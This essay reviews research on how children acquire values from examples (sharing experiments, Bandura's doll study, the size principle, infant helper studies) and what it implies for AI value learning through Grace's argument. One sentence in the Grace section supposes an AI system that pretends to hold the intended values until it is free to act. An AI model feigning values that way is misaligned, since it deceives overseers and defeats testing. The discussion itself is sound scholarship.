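# How humans acquire values from examples and what that implies for value learning in AI systems

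## What values are and how they can be learned from examples

Value learning means having an AI system acquire values from data about people instead of from a written specification. Children also learn values from the people around them, who act, praise, scold and tell stories, and they end up with values that are similar to those people's but seldom identical. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) suggests that if AI systems learn values in roughly the way people do, their errors may be about as large as the differences between one person and another, which may be acceptable.

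### Copying, knowing and valuing

*Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children copy how their parents share. The study included 163 parent–child pairs in the Boston area and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India, with children between 3 and 8 years old. Experimenters privately asked each parent to give away either nine of ten candies or only one. In the main condition, the child watched the parent do this, while in a control group the parent chose out of sight. The child then went behind a screen, where nobody could see, and divided ten candies with another child. After watching a stingy parent, 25% of the American children and 43% of the Indian children gave exactly one candy, which almost nobody did in the control groups. Watching a generous parent made a difference only in India, where 29% of the children gave away exactly nine, against 2% in the control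 group.

An Indian child who gives away nine of ten candies may simply have copied the parent. The child may instead have learned a norm, which is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, or a value. A value is a lasting tendency to treat some outcomes or actions as better than others, and it guides choice and judgment. The screen makes it less likely that the child was only trying to please an onlooker, but it does not distinguish between these possibilities. Matching the parent's number exactly looks more like copying or following a rule than like a general concern for other children. Blake and colleagues suggest that the Indian children may have taken whatever a parent did as the way to do the task. A choice made minutes after the demonstration also cannot show whether the child acquired a lasting tendency.

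Children can know a norm for years before they act on it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers and the chance to share them. The 3- and 4-year-olds gave away 0.50 stickers on average, then said that another child in the same position should give 2.40. A separate group of the same age said that they themselves should give 1.76, so they did not think the norm applied only to others. The gap between what children said they should give and what they gave had nearly closed by ages 7 and 8. In a second study, the younger children correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, which counts against weak willpower as the explanation. The groups were small (only eleven of the youngest children had a real chance to share), but the results are consistent. The youngest children already knew the norm but gave it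 little weight when following it meant giving up something they wanted.

*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which children follow a norm without adopting the value. In the experiment, 99 children aged 9 to 11 watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood. Half saw residents littering, jumping a queue and pocketing money that someone had dropped, while the rest saw the same actors behaving well. The first group then gave a median of 5 out of 13 quarters to a child from that neighbourhood, compared with 6 in the second group. Their own ratings of how acceptable it is to litter, or to keep a neighbour's parcel, did not change, and neither did their willingness to help the experimenters afterwards. They had worked out how people behave in that place and adjusted to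 it while there. The ratings are limited, though, because nearly all the children gave highly prosocial answers from the start, which left little variation to analyse. Schroeder and colleagues also accept that some children may have given less because they wanted to punish people they disapproved of.

Psychologists therefore look for signs that go beyond compliance. As *The emergence of human prosociality* points out, a person may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, whereas a bystander who corrects someone else's breach, with nothing to gain, shows some commitment to the rule. Three-year-olds already do this. *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which they watched a person use an unfamiliar object once and then protested when somebody else used it differently. Norms also influence young children more than other people's preferences do. In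 *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) had 104 children aged three and a half choose items for a tea party and then hear someone endorse different ones. The children switched more often when the speaker presented the alternative as the convention than when the speaker merely liked it, even if the speaker was another child. What children think they ought to do does not always match what they want to do. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), German 6- to 9-year-olds shared more readily when experimenters invited them to share as they thought they ought to than when experimenters invited them to share as they wished.

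An example here is any observed action, judgment, reaction or story from which a learner could infer a value. What the learner infers depends partly on its prior, meaning what it assumes or finds likely before seeing any examples. The candy experiment may illustrate this. American children as young as three recognise an equal split as the norm, and Blake and colleagues suggest that this norm limits how much they give. If so, a parent who gives away nine has little influence, while a stingy parent pushes the child in a direction that self-interest already favours. The learner also has to generalise, which means applying what it took from examples to cases unlike them. The slideshow contained nothing about recycling, carrying an elderly neighbour's groceries or giving away quarters, but the children formed expectations about the first two and changed their behaviour on the third.

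Writers on AI sometimes use "value" differently. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and distinguishes them from instructions, intentions, interests and the preferences that behaviour reveals. For example, someone with an addiction may reliably choose something that harms them, and a system that learned only from those choices would wrongly treat it as good for them. But Gabriel adds that in practice an AI system would have to align with people's beliefs about value, which brings the two usages close together.

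### The routes of value learning in AI

The appeal of learning values is that nobody has to write them all down. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an idealised value learner. It starts with a probability for each way the world might be and, for each of those, a probability for each set of values that might be the correct one. It then picks the action a that maximises

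Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_V P(V | w) · V(w),

where w runs over possible worlds and V over possible sets of values. Observations of people change the probabilities. This differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal. Suppose that an owner calls some of the system's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to seek out the word itself. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else, and so would gain nothing by tricking the owner into uttering it.

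Imitation is the simplest practical route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes behaviour cloning as its most basic form. Developers record situations s and the action a that an expert took in each. They then adjust the system's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, so that the expert's choices become as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log π(a | s). ALVINN, an early self-driving system from the 1980s, learned to steer from human driving in this way. The first stage of training a large language model, which teaches it to predict the next piece of human-written text, is also imitation. The method needs no account of what the driver or writer cares about. Without one, a system that only imitates has little guidance in situations nobody demonstrated, and it can at best match human performance.

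Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's observed behaviour to infer the reward function it appears to be pursuing. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can state it. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and used demonstrations to look for that reward. For driving, the features might be speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues use a similar structure for values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each value gets its own reward,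 and a person's "value system" is the set of weights on them, so two people can share the same values but rank them differently. So far they have tried the method only in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which limits what any such method can recover. But inferring rewards could also achieve more than imitation. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the hope of learning what people care about well enough for an AI system to pursue it more capably than they can.

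Language models usually learn values from human judgments of their output. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model r, commonly by assuming that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness, which, as Sun and van der Schaar note, are hard to capture in a formula. Developers can also replace some of the human raters with a model that compares or revises answers according to principles written in ordinary language. This is a borderline case of value learning because the principles partly specify the values, but how a model interprets an instruction to be fair still depends on the human writing from which it learned the word.

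With all of these approaches, someone still has to decide which people the system should learn from, and whether to exclude the conduct of people who behave badly. Gabriel argues that technical methods cannot settle this, because what people do or believe does not establish what they ought to do.

The difference between knowing and valuing also matters for trained systems. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four language models which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values they should encourage when advising a person with a given problem, then had the same models write the advice. Across 500 problems, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.50 for agreement between the values they chose and those in their advice, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3. Having the models reason in steps beforehand lowered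 the score for three of the four. Another language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators well but far from perfectly, so part of the gap is probably measurement error. The models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Flash and two small open ones, were also well behind the best of late 2026. Still, a model's answers to questions about values are weak evidence of the values that guide the rest of its output.

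### The argument from human variation

Grace calls the distance between an AI system's values and those of the people it was meant to learn from d, here its divergence. The human range is the region of possible values within which the values of actual people fall. Grace's reasoning, which the original spreads over two passages and hedges throughout, comes to this:

1. Humans learn their values substantially from examples.
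2. Human variation and AI divergence therefore come from similar processes and should be of similar size.
3. Divergence within the human range is no worse than what people already accept.

Grace states the first step as a condition and does not argue for it. Whether it holds depends largely on what "substantially" means. Evidence for it would come from studies that vary the examples children see and then follow the children for months, into situations unlike the original one. Blake and colleagues provide weaker evidence, showing that parents influence giving within a single session. Evidence against it would be tendencies that appear before children have had much chance to learn them. Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, found that 19-month-olds repeatedly and spontaneously handed appealing food to a stranger.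 That is early, but children that age have already watched many meals and could have learned from them. Studies of twins and adopted children can also help separate the effects of upbringing from those of inheritance.

The second step needs measurements of people and AI systems on one scale. An AI system's d is the distance between a learner and its own teachers, so the closest human equivalent is the distance between children and the people who raised them. Comparing two adults is less suitable because they may differ only in the examples they grew up with, even if each learned from them perfectly. Grace expects d to shrink with more data. That holds for random error, which averages out as examples accumulate, but not for systematic error, which comes from a wrong prior or from examples that mislead in a consistent direction. Grace also sets aside the case of a system that understands its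 situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its d could be almost anything, and tests of its ordinary behaviour might not reveal this.

Grace's main reason for the third step is that a future shaped by an AI system inside the human range should be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by the values of other people. Observation alone cannot establish this step, because "no worse" is partly a moral judgment, but some of its assumptions can be investigated. Researchers can study how much harm people with unusual values do when they hold power, and how much of the safety of ordinary life comes from laws and incentives that restrain them. They can also use models and simple systems to study whether a small difference in values still has only small effects under strong optimisation, when a system searches a very large set of options for the one that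 scores highest by its own standard.

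## The view that people infer values from examples

Grace's first step is strongest if children can acquire values with the same general learning abilities that they use to learn words or find their way around. Philosophers call this position moral empiricism. Like other defenders of this view, Railton (2017) accepts in *Moral Learning* that every learning system depends on some unlearned structure, but he doubts that this structure has to include an inborn moral faculty, such as the "moral grammar" that some philosophers and psychologists propose.

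### What children take from watching adults

Around 1960, much of the research on social learning concerned reward and punishment. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of aggression through imitation of aggressive models*, tested whether children also learn from watching alone. They divided 36 boys and 36 girls, aged 3 to 5, from Stanford University's nursery school into three groups of 24, matched on ratings of how aggressive the children usually were. Each child in the first group made pictures while an adult in the opposite corner attacked a five-foot inflatable doll. The adult sat on the doll, punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Pow". The second group saw an adult quietly assemble construction toys and ignore the doll, and the third saw no adult. To make every child a little frustrated, the experimenters then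 let each one start playing with some attractive toys and took them away. Observers watched the child play for the next 20 minutes in a different room, which held a smaller doll, a mallet and various gentler toys.

Boys who had watched a man attack the doll scored an average of 25.8 for copied physical aggression, against 2.0 for boys who had seen no adult. For girls the averages were 7.2 and 1.2. About 70% of the children in the two comparison groups copied none of the aggression. Nobody had rewarded the adult or the children, and the children had no chance to practise, so they must have learned the acts by watching. About a third of those who saw the attack also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella".

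Each average for boys or girls with a male or female attacker comes from only six children, but the overall difference is too large to be chance. It is less clear that the children learned anything as general as a value. They mostly copied particular acts. They punched the doll, which children tend to do anyway, about as often as the other groups did, and they were not reliably more aggressive in ways the adult hadn't shown them than children who had seen no adult. Bandura and colleagues also allow that a child may take an adult's attack as a sign that aggression is permitted in that setting. A follow-up study also suggests this. According to course material from the online school Alison, children copied a cartoon character's attacks less than a live adult's, but the cartoon reduced their restraint on aggression just as much.

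Children sometimes pick up something broader than the acts they see. In *The effects of prosocial modeling on young children’s nurturing*, one group saw someone care for another person affectionately, a second saw the care without the affection, and a third saw neutral behaviour. Experimenters then gave each child the chance to look after a child who was pretending to be ill. Hardly any children copied the affection, and all three groups gave about the same amount of practical care. But those who had seen affectionate care were more nurturing in general. This fits better with picking up an attitude than with copying specific acts, although the effect could have been a passing mood.

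Adults also tell children what to value. In 1975 the psychologist J. P. Rushton compared the effects of example and preaching on 140 children aged 7 to 11. Some saw an adult share, and some heard an adult preach about the importance of sharing. Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity* reports that seeing an adult share made the children more generous, and that preaching and explaining worked less well. The adult's example still had an effect when Rushton retested the children several weeks later. This is much better evidence of a lasting tendency than the candy experiment in Boston and Andhra Pradesh, where the children chose within minutes of watching their parents.

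Preaching can still influence children, however. *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher* found that appeals to empathy raised the amount children anonymously donated from their earnings, no matter who made the appeals. The children were also selective about whom they followed. Competent adults, and adults who might later teach at the school, could induce generosity, while an incompetent adult's example tended to discourage it. The evidence for effects that last into adulthood is weaker. A review of research on generosity by the John Templeton Foundation (2018) concludes only that setting an example and discussing generosity may help children become more generous adults. Parents also pass on their genes, so finding that generous parents have generous grown children would not by itself show that the parents' example was responsible.

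### Inferring a rule from a few cases

Children learn rules that cover new cases from only a handful of examples, which imitation does not explain. Adults rarely spell out the scope of a norm, and young children mostly hear "no" and "don't". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people infer these rules by statistical reasoning, mostly without being aware of it. Their account relies mainly on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn what words mean. If several rules fit all the examples, a learner should favour the one that covers the fewest cases, and favour it more strongly with each further example that fits.

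*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides each, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if the ten-sided one did. Each face comes up with probability 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so the twelve rolls favour the six-sided die by a factor of (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

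For rules, the calculation runs as follows. Let |h| be the number of kinds of case that a rule h covers. If each example is a random draw from those cases, the probability of any particular series of n examples under that rule is (1/|h|)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) · (1/|h|)ⁿ,

where P(h) is the learner's prior. Suppose that a broad rule covers eight kinds of case and a narrow rule covers four of those eight. Three examples that all fit the narrow rule have probability (1/4)³ = 1/64 if the narrow rule is the true one and (1/8)³ = 1/512 if the broad rule is. They therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. A learner who began by finding the two equally likely should now give the narrow rule a probability of 8/9, or 89%. A learner who began 8 to 1 in favour of the broad rule would only have reached even odds.

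The size principle depends on the assumption that examples are drawn at random. Suppose the four cases under the narrow rule all happen at home, and parents comment only on what happens at home. The examples would then look the same whichever rule was true, and no number of them would favour the narrow one. A child who still applied the size principle would become more confident in the narrow rule with each example, without good reason.

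Nichols and colleagues used the size principle to explain why people treat many moral rules as rules against acts. A rule against causing some harm covers fewer cases than a rule against both causing it and letting it happen. If all the violations a child hears about are things that somebody did, the size principle favours the narrower rule. *Learning social rules* (2016) reports experiments in which participants saw examples of somebody's action bringing about a forbidden outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with similar results, but not to failures to prevent the outcome unless the examples had included some.

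Participants inferred a rule against an act from a single violation, in which someone brought the outcome about on purpose. This result fits the size principle less well, because with rules of sizes four and eight, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants seem to have expected a rule against acts from the start, as someone who believes moral distinctions are inborn would predict. Ayars and Nichols (2017) argue in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people learn this expectation too. Most rules people encounter forbid acts, so they come to assume a new rule will as well. Ayars and Nichols use the term "overhypothesis" for such a belief about what rules are generally like.

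They tested this by changing which rules participants saw first. In one study, some participants learned three rules that forbade producing an outcome, while others learned three that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that the next, unfamiliar rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another study, three such rules had more influence than one. In the last study, participants who had read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. The expectation can therefore shift within a single session. This makes it plausible that people originally acquired it from experience, but does not prove it, since experience can also modify an inborn tendency.

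A similar experiment tested how people infer whom a norm applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, told 480 adults about an island shared by two invented peoples, whose members wore ribbons equally often. The participants then saw four ribbon-wearers, all from one people, and learned that each was breaking a rule. When the offenders' people made up 20% of the islanders, 28% of judgments extended the rule to the other people. The figure rose to 39% when the two peoples were equal in number and to 48% when the offenders came from an 80% majority. The size principle predicts this pattern, because four offenders in a row from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule applied to everyone. A simple tendency to treat rules as belonging to groups would not produce it, because the two peoples behaved alike throughout.

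The numbers affected people's judgements much less than the formula predicts. If the four offenders are treated as independent draws, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1, in the 20% condition and by only about 2.4 to 1 in the 80% condition. A learner who followed the formula and had no initial preference would hardly ever have extended the rule in the 20% condition. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean towards inclusive rules. They also tested 120 children. Those aged 7 and 8 took the group sizes into account, but those aged 5 and 6 applied the rule to everybody regardless. Much younger children already know many norms, so they cannot have learned all of them by reasoning about group size.

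In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality. For instance, people treat "stealing is wrong" as true everywhere but may treat "marrying a cousin is wrong" as true only by some societies' standards. May explains Nichols's account with the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can infer that each claim is true in the speaker's part of the world. Similarly, widespread disagreement over a moral claim suggests that it is true only relative to some standard, while consensus suggests that it is universal.

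May finds the account convincing for much of what children learn but sees gaps. Many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones. In Nichols's account, people also learn mainly from what parents and society call a violation, which leaves it unclear how anyone comes to reject what they were taught. Attitudes to gay people in the United States changed quickly among old and young alike, and May thinks many people changed their minds because someone they already loved came out. *Learning social rules* raises the related worry that people may learn a rule without understanding its purpose, and so be unable to see when the rule fails to serve that purpose or needs changing. A child using the size principle could learn from examples that only men may vote, and the principle would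 give the child no reason to object.

### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) address both gaps in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, with a mathematical model of how people learn to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and some people's welfare against other people's. Some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while in others it would be shameful to hire a stranger instead of one's brother.

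In the model, a purely selfish person i cares only about their own welfare, Rᵢ. Anyone else also gives weight to the welfare of others:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

Here γᵢ is how much the person cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much they care about a particular person j. Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone they might ever meet, so the model derives it from relationships:

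αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚ fₚ(i, j).

The function fₚ is 1 if relationship p holds between the two people and 0 otherwise. The relationships are kinship, shared group membership, shared humanity, a history of mutual help, and membership of the same cooperative community. A further weight, on oneself, determines γ. The weights w represent the person's general moral outlook, and φ is any special feeling for j that the outlook does not explain.

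A person might put a weight of 0.5 on themselves, 0.4 on kin and 0.1 on all people. Their sister then gets an α of 0.5 and a stranger 0.1. If this person can give up 2 units of welfare so that someone else gains 6, helping the sister changes U by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and helping the stranger changes it by −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. People do not always choose the option with the higher U, so the model sets the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU). With β = 5, the value used in the simulations, this person helps the sister about 92% of the time and the stranger about 3%.

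An observer can use the same reasoning to infer a person's weights from their choices. Someone else might put 0.5 on themselves and 0.5 on all people, and would help the stranger about 92% of the time. A refusal to help has a probability of about 97% under the first outlook and 8% under the second, so seeing one favours the first by about 13 to 1. Over many such choices, with varying costs and benefits, the observer can work out the weights fairly closely. The learner in the model also assumes that people in a group resemble one another, and estimates the group's average outlook together with each member's, so watching a few members indicates what to expect of the rest.

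Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups and had learners observe between 500 and 2,000 choices, most of them made by relatives and members of their own group. The learners soon had good estimates of those people's values but remained very unsure about the other group's. Children are in much the same position, since they mostly see how people close to them behave.

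Knowing other people's weights does not give the learner any of its own. The model adds two processes for this. In external alignment, the learner L moves its weights towards those of the people it cares about, by minimising

Σᵢ α_Lᵢ Σₚ (w_Lₚ − wᵢₚ)².

At first the learner is attached only to a caregiver (a large φ). As it adopts the caregiver's outlook, it begins to care about other people too, and their outlooks start to influence its own. The learner ends up with values close to the caregiver's if the attachment is strong, and close to its group's average if the attachment is weak.

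Internal alignment can produce new outlooks, whereas external alignment can only mix existing ones. It does this by changing the weights until they agree with how the learner feels about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who discovers that his child is gay. His outlook gives the child less weight than his feelings do, and he can reduce the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. This is very close to May's explanation of how Americans changed their minds. The father could also make an exception for his child or love the child less, and the model does not predict which he will do. Hatred works the same way, so a person who comes to hate one outsider may end up caring less about all outsiders.

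In the simulations, whom agents met strongly affected how quickly their concern for others broadened. The society began with narrow loyalties, and in each generation some agents became attached to someone besides their caregiver. When 25% did so and chose at random, concern for people in general became dominant within three generations. When they mostly chose those they already met often, it took about ten. The society's values hardly changed when internal alignment was switched off.

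The model shows that a learner of this kind could acquire a moral outlook from other people's choices. All of its results come from simulated agents, so they are not evidence that children learn this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that the details are unlikely to be fully correct, and they leave out rules such as "do not lie" that hold regardless of the consequences. They also give the learner much in advance, including the list of relationships, who is related to whom, and the feelings that drive internal alignment. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later applied the approach to real people's moral judgments, with the aim of building self-driving cars that can generalise from them.

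### Morality as part of learning about the world

Railton makes the most general case that no special moral faculty is needed, based partly on how much ordinary learning can do. By eight months, for example, infants pick out words in continuous speech by tracking which sounds tend to follow which. Rats that have explored a maze build a mental map of it that includes shortcuts they have never taken. Railton suggests that children build a comparable map of the people around them. Predicting what others will do requires representing what they want and what hurts them, from their own point of view. A child who does this well already has much of what moral judgment needs, including a view of harm and benefit that does not depend on the observer's point of view.

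Some children depart from the norms around them on moral grounds, which would seldom happen if children only absorbed those norms. Railton points to "independent vegetarians", children who from about the age of six refuse meat although their families eat it. They mention animal suffering as a reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. They may well have learned a concern about suffering from how people treat one another, and they seem to have applied it to eating meat though their parents had not. Such children are unusual, though, and it is hard to say how much general learning explains without knowing why most children in the same position go on eating meat.

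Learning from experience also means learning from a biased sample, because a child grows up in one family, in one part of one society. Railton uses this to explain prejudice, which others have attributed to an inborn hostility to outsiders. Implicit bias, or prejudice that shows in quick reactions rather than stated opinions, is not fully established until about the age of six. It also tends to favour high-status groups, so children from a stigmatised group often absorb the negative view of their own group. If people were born preferring their own group, we would expect these children to favour theirs. If Railton is right, more examples of the same kind would not correct the error, because it is systematic, but different examples might. Contact between groups does reduce bias, especially when people work together towards a common goal.

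### Knowing a norm and caring about it

All this may explain how people learn what others value, but not why they come to value it themselves. An anthropologist can infer a community's norms from a few dozen cases and feel no obligation to follow them. The participants who worked out the ribbon rule had no reason to care about ribbons. The sticker experiment from Boston shows the same gap in young children, who knew they should share but mostly did not.

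Nichols, in *Rational Rules*, replies that people are built to follow rules in general, so representing a rule in the basic way brings some motivation to follow it. This would explain why people feel bound by arbitrary rules, including the rules of games. But the motivation must often be weak, or the younger children in Boston would have given away more stickers. A rule also doesn't settle what a person thinks is right overall. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found that people distinguish breaking a moral rule from doing something wrong all things considered.

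Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute the motivation to attachment. A child takes on the caregiver's values because the child already cares about the caregiver, while the anthropologist has no such bond and stays unmoved. Railton attributes the motivation to empathy. Imagining someone else's pain activates some of the same brain systems as being in pain, and people mainly imagine how bad the pain is. By around the end of their first year, infants who see someone in distress begin to attend more to that person than to their own upset. Further support comes from people with dementia affecting the front of the brain. Some lose much of their moral sensitivity while their beliefs about right and wrong stay the same, so those beliefs evidently do not produce moral concern on their own.

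These replies make the view more credible as an account of humans, but each adds something that the examples do not contain. Nichols adds a readiness to follow rules, and Railton adds a capacity to feel for others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add attachment. They also treat the inclination to give other people's welfare at least some weight as part of a universal human core, which children do not have to infer.

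### What the view implies for Grace's first step

On this view, Grace's first step, that humans learn their values substantially from examples, is true, but it applies more to the content of values than to their force. Examples teach a child how far a norm extends and how much more a brother counts than a stranger, and societies differ widely on such questions. The child's concern for other people comes at least partly from elsewhere. An AI system could therefore infer the same norms as a child from the same examples and still not share the child's values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that start with abstract moral principles and adjust the weights to the people they observe. Those principles would supply some of what the child brings, but developers would have to choose them, and more examples might not correct a poor choice.

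The view also complicates comparisons between children's values and those of the people who raised them. Some of the differences are errors, because children see few examples, mostly from one part of society. But a six-year-old in a meat-eating family who gives up meat out of concern for animals has taken that concern further than the parents did, rather than misreading their example. Measuring how much children's values differ from their parents' would count both kinds of difference, so it would overstate how badly people learn.

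## The view that moral values are partly inborn

Moral nativists hold that some moral knowledge or concern is inborn. They accept that children learn a great deal from examples and that what they learn differs between societies, but they argue that the examples are too few and too ambiguous to explain all of children's moral judgments. If they are right, the first step of Grace's argument holds for only part of what people value.

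### The analogy with grammar

The argument comes from linguistics. An English-speaking child learns to turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" The child could do this by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy", which the first rule turns into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Young children make many mistakes with such questions, but hardly ever that one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children seldom hear a sentence that would rule out the first, simpler rule, so they must be born expecting rules that depend on the structure of a sentence. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

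Three- and four-year-olds already use a person's intention to tell apart two acts with the same result, and five-year-olds have some grasp of negligence. Because children can't see intentions, they have to judge a case by breaking the event down into what the person was aiming at, what they did to achieve it and what happened as a side effect. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks people do this with unconscious rules, a "moral grammar", much as they analyse sentences without knowing how.

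Adults' judgments about runaway trains are the best-known evidence. The psychologist Marc Hauser, with Mikhail and others, put several such cases to thousands of people online. More than 80% thought it permissible to turn a train away from five people onto a side track where it would kill one. Just over 10% thought it permissible to push a man into the train's path to save the same five. Most of those who judged the two cases differently could not give a principle that justified the difference. Mikhail thinks people judge them differently because they follow a rule against deliberately attacking someone, together with the principle of double effect, which can permit a harm that is only a foreseen side effect of doing good. Adults who cannot state a principle are unlikely to have taught it to their children in words.

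The philosopher Susan Dwyer starts from a different ability, that of telling moral rules from conventions. By the age of about three or four, children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Parents say "don't" in both cases and rarely explain that only one of the rules depends on authority. Dwyer concludes that the distinction must be inborn. Hauser allows more room for culture, and suggests in the 2006 book *Moral Minds* that people are born with general moral principles that have a few open settings, much as some linguists believe people are born with open settings for word order. A culture would fix the moral settings, for example by deciding whose life the rule against killing protects, and examples would help a child choose among the inborn options.

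### Are the examples really so poor?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks children get rich evidence about morality. Adults often correct children's conduct, though they seldom correct their grammar. When a child hits someone, parents tend to point to the victim's pain, and when a child breaks a rule of dress or manners, they are more likely to mention order or what people expect. A child who notices this difference has the information that Dwyer says is missing. Prinz also doubts that the proposed moral principles are universal, since many societies have approved of killing outsiders, sometimes as entertainment. Limits on violence within the group are much more common, but a group without them would probably not last long, so we don't need an inborn rule to explain why they are common. In Prinz's view, morality is a by-product of other abilities, including emotion, imitation and the understanding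 of other minds.

Kim Sterelny, also a philosopher, agrees with the nativists that children acquire norms reliably and that evolution probably contributed to this. But Sterelny thinks much of the reliability comes from adults, who organise what children encounter. They tell stories, gossip about neighbours, give children small responsibilities and comment on the children's quarrels. People also state many moral rules aloud and argue about them, which they hardly ever do with the rules of grammar. An argument can persuade someone that eating meat is wrong, whereas no argument makes an ungrammatical sentence sound right. Sterelny adds that nativists have no good account of what this explicit moral reasoning is for.

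Nichols's work on the size principle also helps the critics, because it shows how a few examples could teach a rule against acts without any inborn preference for such rules. It does less to explain the train cases. Turning the train and pushing the man are both acts, so the difference has to lie in whether the death is a means or a side effect. A child with no notion of a side effect could not consider a rule based on that difference, and so could not come to favour it. Mikhail says the moral grammar supplies this notion. Railton would say it comes from the general ability to work out what other people are trying to do, which children use for much besides morality. The poverty of the stimulus is consistent with both accounts, because both give the child more than the examples contain. It does count against the idea that a learner with no such concepts could get them from the examples alone.

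### Do infants prefer helpers?

Infants have had very little moral instruction, so a preference for kind behaviour in the first year of life would be more direct evidence. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, then all at Yale University, reported such a preference. Infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then let the infant reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

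When the object had no eyes and did not move by itself, infants did not favour the shape that pushed it uphill, though they should have if they simply liked upward pushes. Infants in further groups preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer, though these groups had only eight infants each. Hamlin and colleagues suggested that the ability to evaluate others this way might be a foundation for moral thought and was probably not taught.

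Other laboratories had mixed results. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues in New Zealand pointed out that the climber had bounced happily at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bouncing to the bottom, infants tended to choose the hinderer, as though they liked whichever character they saw with the bouncing. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in the New Zealand version did not point up the hill, so the infants may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that about two in three infants chose the kinder character across the published studies, well below the original figure.

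ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, then carried out a much larger test. Kelsey Lucca led the project, Hamlin took part, and the results appeared in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The laboratories registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants at 37 sites on five continents. The analysis included 567 of these infants, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the scenes with a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In comparison scenes with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

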